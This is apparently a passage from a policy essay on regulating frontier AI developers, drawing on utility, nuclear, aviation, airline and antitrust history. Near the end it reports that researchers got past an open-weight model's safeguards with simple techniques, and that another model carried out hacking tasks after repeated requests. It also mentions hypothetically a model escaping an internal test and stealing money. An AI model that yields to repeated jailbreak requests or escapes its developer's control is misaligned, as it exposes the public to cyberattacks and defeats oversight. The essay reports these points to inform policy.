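The two sides disagreed about whether PG&E had underspent. The staff's auditor calculated that from 1997 to 2010 it spent $156.5 million less on gas transmission and storage than the commission had allowed. PG&E's expert calculated that it spent $304 million more. *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, from his firm, Brattle, maintains that spending equaled or exceeded the authorized amounts. The experts mostly agreed on what PG&E had spent but disagreed about what it was supposed to spend, because most of the settlements set total revenue without stating how much was for maintenance and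 new pipe. For 2004, when the commission did state the amounts, both experts found that PG&E had underspent by about $70 million.

They also agreed that the gas transmission business had earned over $400 million more than it needed for its authorized 11.2 percent return on equity. The case shows that putting safety money into prices doesn't ensure that a company spends it on safety. The extra profit doesn't prove that budget cuts caused the explosion. A PG&E witness testified that the cuts had not affected planned inspections of the section that burst, and the staff replied that the plan itself was inadequate.

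In 2015 the commission imposed a $1.6 billion penalty on PG&E. Two commission judges had found 2,425 violations and proposed a $950 million fine (Yip-Kikugawa and Wetzell, 2015, *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision*). The commission's president proposed an alternative that reduced the fine to $300 million and directed $850 million to pipeline safety, and the final penalty used those figures (*Decision Different of President Picker*, 2015). PG&E's shareholders would earn no profit on most of the safety work because the company couldn't add it to its rate base (Public Utilities Fortnightly, *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations*). Customers received most of the rest of the penalty as a $400 million credit on their bills.

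California has since tried to track safety spending more closely. CPUC's *PG&E Spending Accountability Report* compares the safety spending approved in 2014 with how the company used it, and the commission planned similar reports on the other large utilities. The state also hired an accounting firm to audit six utilities' spending on wildfire prevention, and the California Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (2021) published the results. An AI commission would need both a stated safety budget and audits of this kind from the start.

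### Nuclear safety after price regulation ended

If letting companies recover safety costs made them safer, nuclear plants should have become less safe when they lost that protection. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those still under price regulation, to control for nationwide trends, such as better technology, that affected both groups.

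Safety did not get worse at the plants that changed hands, and it may have improved. Hausman found fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and workers received less radiation. Electricity generation at the plants also rose, by about 10 percentage points according to earlier research that she cites. In an article about the study, Hausman suggests that the new owners took better care of their plants because shutdowns cost them more. A reactor that produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day and earns $25 per megawatt-hour above its running costs loses $600,000 each day it is closed. A price-regulated utility may be able to pass much of that loss on to customers.

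Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, dispute the improvement. They corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Both papers are consistent with ending price regulation not making the plants less safe, but the evidence that it made them safer is weak. Neither paper could measure the risk of a meltdown, because meltdowns are too rare.

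Hausman's explanation depends on a safety regulator that can close a dangerous plant. Without one, an owner might keep running a plant with a fault that would not stop it from producing electricity. The prospect of losing sales during a halt could give an AI developer an equally strong incentive to operate safely. A complete halt would cost OpenAI about $34 million a day, based on the earlier estimate of its margin. But a model does not shut down automatically when it helps a criminal, so a regulator would have to detect the danger and order the halt.

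### Approving changes: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a new control system, called MCAS, to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The FAA had licensed the plane and had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees.

Boeing first designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. During development, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and made the system work at lower speeds. In 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. The FAA therefore approved an airplane with a more powerful system than the one those engineers had reviewed.

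The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 people, while about 1,500 Boeing employees did approval work on the government's behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who did this work, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and changes to them.

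Delegation is hard to avoid because the manufacturer knows the product best, but it can leave the regulator knowing too little to tell which changes matter. An AI developer could cause the same problem by testing a model as a chatbot and later giving it permission to move money or run laboratory equipment. The weights would be unchanged, but the original tests would be weak evidence about the new risk. A duty to get approval for major changes should therefore cover changes to a model's tools and permissions as well as further training.

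Unlike Boeing's delegates, who were part of Boeing, independent verification organizations would at least be separate from the developer, but developers might still pay them. Lorica compares private AI testers with credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis and were paid by the banks that issued them. He prefers the model of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards.

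### Halting a model that customers depend on

The 737 MAX also shows how hard it is to halt a product already in use. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and told airlines to remind pilots how to respond to the malfunction. It grounded the planes only after the second crash, and after most other countries had done so.

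For a utility the problem is worse, because the law usually forbids it to abandon its customers without permission. A regulator that wanted both continuity and safety would have to weigh them. Let V be what a model is worth to its customers each day, and f the fraction of that value they would keep by switching to a substitute. If p is the daily chance of a disaster that the model would make possible, and H is the harm, a halt is worthwhile when

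p × H > (1 − f) × V.

A model with a one-in-10,000 chance each day of causing $500 billion in damage has an expected harm of $50 million a day. If the model is worth $100 million a day and has no substitute, halting it costs more than it saves. If customers can switch to an older model that provides 80 percent of the value, the halt costs only $20 million a day and is clearly worthwhile.

The regulator could improve the fallback in advance by requiring a developer to keep the last approved model ready to run, practice switching to it and tell customers which functions they would lose. It could also require hospitals and other critical users to test a second supplier's model. Grid operators similarly keep enough spare capacity to replace their largest power plant, so the NRC can close a reactor without causing a blackout.

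Competition makes a halt easier for customers, because other developers can serve them. It can also make the halt less effective, because attackers can switch developers just as easily. If several models have the same dangerous ability, the order has to cover all of them, and no order can recall weights that have already been published.

### Serving everyone and refusing the dangerous

A neutrality rule protects customers from arbitrary refusals, but preventing misuse sometimes requires refusing service. Railroads have faced a version of this conflict, because they must carry dangerous chemicals that meet federal safety rules even if they object to the risk. In 2009 Union Pacific asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal railroad regulator, to excuse it from quoting prices for some long shipments of chlorine through large cities. The board denied the request. Under that approach,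 the government rather than the carrier decides which cargo is too dangerous to ship.

A duty to serve customers would work badly for AI unless the government also set detailed standards for misuse. A railroad knows what is in a tank car, but a developer has to guess what a customer intends. Suppose a developer has 200,000 customers, 20 of whom plan serious harm. Its screening catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, or about 2,000 customers. Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged customers is dangerous. If every innocent customer it flagged could sue for unlawful refusal, the developer would have a strong reason to screen less.

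A developer could often restrict a customer's access to particular functions instead of refusing service entirely. An unverified account might lose access to advanced virology but keep using the model for accounting, while a laboratory that had proved its identity and safety procedures could use both. The neutrality rule would allow this difference because only the laboratory had been verified, but it would require equal treatment of all laboratories that had passed the same checks.

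A regulator could also approve a developer's misuse policy in advance. Refusals that followed the policy would be presumed lawful, and a customer could get a quick outside review. The policy would also have to apply to the developer's own applications, which would make it harder to use safety as an excuse for cutting off a competitor. If a developer refused to serve a rival coding company, citing cyberattack risk, but gave its own coding agent the same abilities without the same checks, the regulator would have good reason to doubt the explanation.

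### Can rivals agree to slow down?

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California. They alleged an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They also want to represent other paying subscribers.

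American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly. Good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court held that defendants can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

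The subscribers still have to prove an agreement. Executives who publicly support the same idea haven't necessarily promised one another anything, and each company might slow down for its own reasons. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged that competition pressures companies not to slow down alone, and asked for government support. That statement explains why the companies might want an agreement, but asking the government for a rule is generally lawful.

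The plaintiffs object to a private agreement to slow down. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But slowing down alone is expensive. In the earlier example, a 90-day delay cost OpenAI about $600 million, and it would lose more if customers left for a rival's new release. If every leading developer waited, customers would have fewer alternatives.

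A regulator can remove that disadvantage by ordering all developers to wait. A developer that obeys a federal order isn't making an agreement with its competitors, and Congress could expressly protect compliance from antitrust claims. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth would work through such orders. Informal encouragement offers much less protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials knew about it and went along with it. A voluntary accord at the White House therefore wouldn't necessarily protect companies that used it to agree on a slower pace.

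Amodei had asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that they didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption to collaborate, because they could use it to stifle competition.

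An order would answer part of Hawley's objection, as long as the companies didn't write it together. The regulator could collect test results from each developer separately, decide on a limit itself and publish its reasons. It could also have the limit expire on a set date unless it found new evidence to justify renewal.

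## Would regulation protect the dominant companies from competition?

Senator Hawley fears that AI companies would use an antitrust exemption to stifle competition, but ordinary regulation can also protect established companies. Newcomers may be unable to afford compliance, a regulator may refuse them a permit, and officials who rely on the industry for expertise and later jobs may come to favor it. Critics of AI licensing tend to call all three regulatory capture, but compliance costs can keep newcomers out even when the regulator is completely independent.

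### Compliance costs

Much of the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on how many customers it has. Suppose, using invented numbers, every developer has to spend $20 million a year on tests, audits and security. The table shows how this would affect three developers, and what each would pay if they instead split the $60 million total in proportion to revenue.

| Annual revenue | $20 million as a share of revenue | Payment if costs follow revenue |
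|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | $0.12 million |
| $500 million | 4% | $1.2 million |
| $25 billion | 0.08% | $58.7 million |

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) makes this argument about the EU's AI Act. It cites a 2025 study by Bignami and colleagues that found large compliance burdens, and adds that established companies can manage these costs while start-ups may not. The effect on competition is harder to document than the burden, because nobody can count the companies that never started.

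Compliance costs probably matter least at the frontier. For a newcomer that spends $3.9 billion on a training run, another $20 million adds about 0.5 percent. On the earlier estimates, a developer one year behind spends about $430 million, so the same $20 million adds about 5 percent. A developer two years behind spends about $50 million, so it adds 40 percent. The rule would therefore do little to protect the leaders from one another, but it could drive out the low-cost followers that hold down prices for routine work.

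A waiting period before release can widen the dominant companies' lead if newcomers have to wait longer than they do. If every developer waits 90 days, a follower that was six months behind is still six months behind. But a company that has been through the process five times may get its approval in 30 days while a newcomer waits 120, which puts the newcomer another three months behind.

The usual remedy is to exempt small developers, as California does by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But a sharp threshold may discourage growth. A developer with a 10% profit margin that had to spend $20 million when it crossed the threshold would need another $200 million in sales to earn that back. Duties that increase gradually would avoid this problem. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) recommends requirements proportional to a model's capability,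 free compliance software, grants for academic and nonprofit developers, and regulatory sandboxes, where start-ups can try products under supervision with lighter rules.

An exemption based on revenue also excuses a small company that has a dangerous model. Public funding of tests is a better remedy in that case, because the regulator can test the model without bankrupting its developer. Under a levy proportional to revenue, as in the last column of the table, the largest companies would pay for most of the testing. The developer would still have to pay for its own security and for the staff who answer the regulator's questions.

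### How the airline regulator kept newcomers out

A permit requirement can keep competitors out much more effectively than compliance costs do. Stigler's study of electricity prices had made economists doubt the benefits of regulation, and in 1971 he published a general theory of why it so often disappoints. He wrote that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes that sentence in applying his theory to AI. A commentary by Coglianese for the GW Regulatory Studies Center lists the four things Stigler thought companies want from government: subsidies, control over entry, rules about substitute or complementary products, and fixed prices. Stigler considered government control of entry far more effective than anything companies could do for themselves, such as keeping prices low to discourage rivals.

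Companies often get the rules they want because they have more at stake than any one customer. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $2 a year and brings three companies $200 million in total. Hardly any customer will write to Congress about $2, but each company could spend tens of millions of dollars on lobbying and still profit.

One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which controlled American airlines' routes and fares from 1938. *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry* (Levine, 1976) says that Congress passed the law establishing these controls largely at the industry's request, to protect existing airlines from new ones. Sixteen major airlines received certificates for the routes they already flew. Anyone else who wanted to fly a major interstate route had to prove that "public convenience and necessity" required the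 service.

The board never accepted such proof from a new airline. Ascik (1978), in *Airline Deregulation*, counted 79 airlines that had applied for a major-route certificate since 1950, often offering lower fares, and all failed. Some were surely weak applicants, but that can't explain all 79 failures when the market had grown about 240-fold since 1938. Over the same period, mergers reduced the sixteen original airlines to ten.

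The board also protected the major airlines from each other. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) reports that an airline that wanted to fly a competitor's route had to show that it would not harm the competitor. In 1958, 23 of the 100 largest routes were each effectively served by one airline, and another 57 by two.

Small airlines did enter, but the board mostly confined them to feeder routes from small towns, and in 1978 they still carried less than a tenth of domestic traffic. More than 150 others started from 1944 on through a loophole in the certificate requirement. They introduced cheap coach-class travel, but from 1964 they could fly only charters. Congress should therefore write any exemption for small AI developers into the statute, so that a regulator can't narrow it once those developers start taking customers from the leaders.

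Passengers paid higher fares because of this protection. The board had no power over flights within California, and until 1965 the state could not control entry either. Borenstein and Rose quote a comparison from that year, when the lowest fare from Boston to Washington was $24.65 and a California airline charged $11.43 for a route only 59 miles shorter, using the same type of aircraft. Defenders of the board replied that California airlines flew only busy routes and had no duty to serve small towns. That explains some of the difference, but Boston to Washington was also a busy route.

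High fares did not make the airlines very profitable. They couldn't compete on price, so they competed by offering more flights, and by the early 1970s their planes were flying more than half empty. Protected companies can waste much of the money they make by overcharging, so an industry's modest profits are not evidence that its regulator is independent.

A 1972 survey of such studies by the economist William Jordan found that regulation raised prices where companies would otherwise have competed, as in transportation, but had little effect where a monopoly already existed, as in electricity (described in Chicago Booth Review). The electricity finding is less certain because Stigler and Friedland's study contained errors. If the transportation finding also holds for AI, a restrictive permit would do the most damage while several developers are competing closely.

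### Licenses that left entry open

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 kept the airline license but no longer required applicants to show that the public needed their service. They had to be "fit, willing, and able" to provide it, according to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*. New airlines quickly entered the market. The FAA's safety rules stayed in force, and Borenstein and Rose find little evidence that economic regulation had significantly affected safety in either direction.

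The gain to passengers is harder to measure. After inflation, fares fell by 2.0 percent a year in the decade after 1978, about the same as the 2.1 percent a year in the decade before. Borenstein and Rose calculate that fares in 2011 were 26 percent below what the board's old formula would have set, a saving of about $31 billion that year. However, the formula assumed planes that were 55 percent full, and in 2011 they were 83 percent full. Adjusting for the fuller planes eliminates the saving. But that adjustment assumes that airlines would also have filled their planes under the old rules, which their record in the 1970s makes unlikely.

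An AI license could follow the 1978 model. The MONITOR Act and the other current proposals would have the regulator assess whether a model is dangerous, not whether customers need another developer. Congress could go further and forbid the regulator to consider how many developers there are or how an approval would affect existing ones.

A vague safety test can still keep out new competitors. If a rule required "industry-leading" safeguards, the leading companies would define the standard through their own spending, and a newcomer with a cheaper but equally effective method might fail. A regulator would have less room to favor any company if it published measurable standards in advance, decided each application by a deadline and gave reasons for each refusal. Measurable standards are difficult to write for loss of control, because nobody yet knows how to measure that risk.

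### Is licensing both unenforceable and harmful to competition?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), a month after Altman asked the Senate for licensing. They object to what they call non-proliferation, a system in which only licensed companies may build the most capable models.

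Kapoor and Narayanan argue first that governments couldn't enforce licensing. Malicious developers would ignore the law, so officials would have to monitor data centers for large training runs. As training became cheaper, they would have to monitor more data centers, in every country. Kapoor and Narayanan note that training an image-recognition system to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They also estimate that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, could be trained for less than $1 million. Its training used 384 chips for 60 days. At the rental prices they cite, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes a bulk discount.

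Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that a license would provide a few years' delay at most. Training costs have since fallen faster than in their image-recognition example, which implies that costs halved about every 15 months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost for language models halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost less than $1 million in under seven years.

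Critics argue that licensing would also concentrate the industry and spread the flaws of a few models more widely. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, they may all reject the same person. A few companies would also gain influence over what people can say and come to believe.

Licensing can be hard to enforce and still protect dominant companies from competition. If honest companies obey and criminals don't, it would reduce legitimate competition while leaving the worst developers untouched. How far this happens depends on the kind of license. A government may struggle to find a secret training run, but it can easily find a company that advertises its model to American businesses. A license to release a model is therefore much easier to enforce than a license to train one, though it would not stop someone from using an illegal model in private or downloading one published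 abroad.

A delay of a few years may also be worth having, because it would give hospitals and banks time to fix weaknesses that a new model could exploit, and vaccine makers time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about concentration is strong against a system that limits who may build models, but weaker against one that approves any developer whose model meets a standard.

They also describe the companies' lobbying for licenses as regulatory capture in itself, and warn that if it succeeded, AI companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who lacked expertise. Critics repeated the charge after the companies published their own legislative proposals in 2026. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

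The proposals give some support to the charge, though not in the form Kapoor and Narayanan expected. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's October draft would leave the government little or no power to block a model, and would override some state laws. These terms would protect the companies from strict regulators more than from new competitors. Regulatory capture can produce weak rules as well as high barriers to entry, and exempting small developers does not fix weak rules. The better remedy is for legislators to get independent advice on each provision, since a rule that benefits a company can also be good for the public.

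### Regulators who depend on the industry

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists three channels of regulatory capture that are subtler than bribery: companies know more than officials do, people move between regulators and companies, and companies influence which questions the regulator takes up. All three are likely in AI, where developers know their models best and can pay staff far more than the government can.

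A government can limit moves to industry by barring officials from working for a company they supervised for a period after they leave, such as two years. AI changes quickly, so by then an official's inside knowledge would have lost much of its value. The delay would also deter engineers from joining the regulator, but the government could pay them while they wait. If it employed 282 inspectors, as in the earlier calculation for 47 developers, and a fifth left each year, paying each of them $250,000 a year for two years would cost about $28 million a year.

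Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to a single government regulator partly because he thinks officials would find it hard not to defer to companies that know more than they do. He is at least as worried about lobbying by doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, who all stand to lose from AI. A central regulator would give them one place to press for restrictions. They might, for example, persuade it to require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

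Ball also asks why people who distrust monopolies want the government to have a monopoly on regulation. He expects a federal agency to adopt new technology slowly and to be underfunded even when both parties support it. He points to the outdated computer systems at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. But he concedes that the American and British AI safety institutes managed to hire capable staff.

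The opposite danger is that the government may use its power over developers for its own ends, which *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* calls coordinator abuse. A president could delay the models of a company that had criticized him. Dividing the work among several evaluators makes both capture and political abuse harder, because a company or a president would have to influence all of them.

A less drastic alternative is to keep the government in charge but have others gather the information. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warned in 2023 that a new AI super-regulator could duplicate or contradict existing agencies. It suggested that incident reports and outside audits, overseen by the government, could let officials check companies' claims without a much larger staff.

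### Private certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball's own proposal would create a market in regulation. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of them or none. If it passed an audit each year, it would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

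Under Ball's plan, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could sue the criminal but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer wouldn't be protected if its own model escaped from an internal test and stole the money. Ball compares this with electricity, where a power company may have to pay for a fire that its lines start, but not for a crime that a customer commits with its power. He also argues that lawsuits compensate victims inefficiently, since only about half of the money reaches them, but a victim of misuse might get nothing under his plan. He suggests that legislators could withhold full protection above some level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage.

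Competition among certifiers could help small developers. One certifier might specialize in start-ups and another in open-weight models, and each would lose business if it demanded needless paperwork. Newcomers could also go without certification. They would remain open to lawsuits, but people usually sue the company with the most money. The greater difficulty is that banks and hospitals might buy only from certified developers, and newcomers would then need the voluntary certificate to enter the market.

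Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball proposes letting the commission revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would end the legal protection of every developer that certifier had approved. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax, even if their own models were safe.

This works only if the commission is likely enough to act. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $10 million a year, and losing protection would cost the developer $2 billion in lawsuits. The developer should choose a stricter certifier if the lenient one has more than a one-in-200 chance of losing its license each year. If the commission acts only after a catastrophe, and the developer thinks a catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $2 million a year. That is less than the $10 million saved, so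 the developer is better off financially with the lenient certifier.

The commission might also hesitate to punish a certifier that had become too important. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used the same one, revoking its license would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong. Limiting each certifier's market share would reduce this problem. Randomly assigning developers to certifiers would also reduce it, but would remove the choice that Ball relies on to keep costs down.

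Ball also suggests restricting the certifiers' ties to industry by making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked for developers off the certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. His plan's main weakness for safety is that it's voluntary, so a careless developer that doesn't fear lawsuits can ignore it. MONITOR would make outside evaluation compulsory.

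### Which rules entrench the most?

A permit granted only when the market needs another supplier protects dominant companies the most, as the airline record shows. Full utility regulation nearly requires such a permit, because approved prices hold only where customers have no other supplier. A license to train models, issued at an official's discretion, would be the next most restrictive. A release license with published standards would restrict entry less, and reporting duties that exempt small companies would hardly affect it. A neutrality rule might help newcomers that build applications.

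A more concentrated industry would be easier to supervise, which might lead some advocates of regulation to accept it, but the government would save little money. If an inspector costs $500,000 a year including overhead, a team of six at each of 47 developers costs $141 million, and teams at three developers cost $9 million. The $132 million saving is about half a percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue in March. If less competition raised prices by even 1 percent, customers would lose more than the government saved. A shortage of experts may limit supervision more than money does, but a regulator can respond by sending resident teams only to developers with the most dangerous models.

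A better safety argument for having fewer developers is that each one adds risk. Suppose every frontier developer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing control of a model that then does $500 billion of damage. Each developer would then add $500 million a year in expected harm, far more than the $3 million it costs to inspect one. If a security standard cut the risk to one in 100,000, the expected harm would fall to $5 million a year.

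If only a few companies could afford to meet a standard that strict, the loss of competition would be worth accepting. Limiting the number of developers would be a poor substitute, because it could keep a careless incumbent in business and shut out a careful newcomer.

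## How should policy differ if AI models become interchangeable?

Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies are enormous but have no market power. In their scenario, world output grows by 10 percent a year, from about $110 trillion now to $672 trillion in 2045. By then four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of the economy, and each takes in $10 trillion a year. They compete so hard with one another and with fast followers that their prices barely exceed the cost of energy and computing. Each keeps about 1 percent of its revenue as profit, like an American grocery chain. That profit, $100 billion a year, is a smaller share of world output than Google's is today.

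Such a market would result from commoditization, in which rival models become close substitutes and sell for little more than they cost to run. Goldstein and Salib don't predict it, but it has begun for simpler work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models can do a task of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can, and that either kind is adequate for tasks under eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but industry analysts also take commoditization seriously. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write that it would be disastrous for the leading developers' profit margins.

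### Safety budgets at a 1 percent margin

A company with $100 billion in annual revenue can afford a lot of safety research. A $100 million research budget would take only 0.1 percent of that revenue. A safeguard that adds to the cost of every answer is much harder to afford. The table compares this company with one that has the same revenue but keeps 40 percent of it, assuming that nearly all of both companies' costs vary with use.

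| | 1% margin | 40% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Annual profit | $100 billion | $4,000 billion |
| Profit lost if monitoring adds 0.5% to running costs | $49.5 billion (half) | $30 billion (under 1%) |
| Profit lost by refusing customers who bring in 1% of revenue | $1 billion (1%) | $40 billion (1%) |

The monitoring would cost the low-margin developer half its profit, and raising its price to cover the cost would drive customers to cheaper rivals. Turning away suspicious customers is easier because each brings in so little profit. Doing so would cost more if the developer also had large fixed costs, since fewer customers would remain to cover them. Thin margins therefore mainly threaten safeguards that make every answer slower or more expensive, such as monitoring and human review.

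They also discourage research that rivals can copy. A developer that publishes a safer training method bears the whole cost of discovering it, while its competitors get it for free. Governments could fund such research with a levy. A levy of 0.1 percent on the four companies' revenue would raise $40 billion a year.

If the law required all four companies to install the monitoring, they could pass its total cost of about $200 billion a year on to customers. The requirement would be worthwhile if it prevented more than that amount of harm, but it would have to apply to every seller, because a foreign company offering an equally good open-weight model without monitoring could undercut all four.

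### Price control and neutrality lose their purpose

Price control could barely help customers in this market and could do serious damage. A regulator that set prices 2 percent too low would turn each company's $100 billion profit into a $100 billion loss. Electricity commissions have misjudged the return investors need by more than that.

A neutrality rule would also add little protection, because a customer that one developer refused could buy from another the same day. But if all the developers used the same screening service, a business that it wrongly flagged could not buy from any of them, so a right to a quick outside review would still be useful.

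Ordinary antitrust law would remain important. Four sellers of the same product have a reason to fix prices, because raising them together by 1 percent would double their profits.

Lawmakers may find it hard to repeal rules that no longer have a purpose. Goldstein and Salib quote an economics textbook's complaint that regulation often outlasts the natural monopoly. Trucks began to take business from American railroads in the 1920s. Congress responded in 1935 by extending federal control of prices and entry to interstate trucking, and kept most of those controls until 1980.

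### Release licenses lose their grip

A release license keeps a dangerous ability from people who would misuse it only until they can download another model with the same ability. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, can write a complete exploit (a program that uses a software flaw to break into a computer) without human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude's. They published this for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the British government's AI Security Institute had a similar experience with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model occasionally refused a hacking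 task, but did it after testers repeated the request a few times.

If a regulator now refuses to license a closed model that is as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, criminals can still use GLM-5.3. The refusal mainly affects honest customers, who lose access to a model with better safeguards.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed that a regulator treat a model's ability as dangerous only if the model significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it. This is a sensible test to apply before a release, but developers could exploit it. If ten developers in turn each release a model that is 5 percent better at hacking than the last, no single release adds much, but the tenth model is 63 percent better than the one available before the first release. A regulator could prevent this by comparing all the models released in a year with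 what people could already use at the start of that year.

Congress could also require a license to publish a model's weights. That would bind American publishers such as Amazon, but the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. An American ban would therefore leave the most capable open-weight model available to everyone.

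Mozilla says Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary review covers certain closed models but reportedly no open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### What a few months' delay can buy

A license can still restrict a dangerous ability until an open-weight model has it too. AISI describes this delay as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar.

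The lag varies by capability. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general capability since January 2026 at four months. The lag in cyber capability is longer, at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months in its cyber tests in the summer of 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

A regulator that relied on general benchmarks could badly misjudge a particular danger. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when it came out. But when the British and American governments jointly tested its hacking ability, it scored 32.2 percent, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

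To see what six months could buy, return to Northgate, the imaginary developer whose model Plover can break into hospital networks:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1 | Northgate finishes Plover and gives it to evaluators |
| February 1 | The regulator refuses general release but licenses Plover for security teams and makers of hospital software |
| May 1 | Last day to finish a repair that hospitals can install in time, if installation takes two months |
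| July 1 | Another developer publishes an open-weight model that is equally good at hacking |

The software makers have three useful months, from February 1 to May 1. If Plover quickly finds 10,000 serious flaws and they repair 1,500 a month, hospitals will have repairs for 4,500 of them by July. In general, the share of flaws that defenders fix in time is

r(L − a − i) / N,

where N is the number of flaws, r is the number of repairs a month, L is the lag in months, a is the time before defenders get access and i is the time hospitals need to install a repair. The result can't exceed 100 percent.

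| Lag | 1,500 repairs a month | 3,000 repairs a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 0% |
| 4 months | 15% | 30% |
| 6 months | 45% | 90% |
| 10 months | 100% | 100% |

Doubling the rate of repairs helps as much as doubling the useful time, and it may be much cheaper. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year and finishes 50 repairs, each repair costs $5,000, and 4,500 more would cost $22.5 million. By the earlier estimate, a 90-day delay would cost OpenAI alone about $600 million. Finding enough engineers who know the software would probably be harder than paying them.

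Events in 2026 roughly followed this timeline. In April, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say it helped them find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived. In September, they announced that similarly capable models were now available to attackers. By October, the program had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

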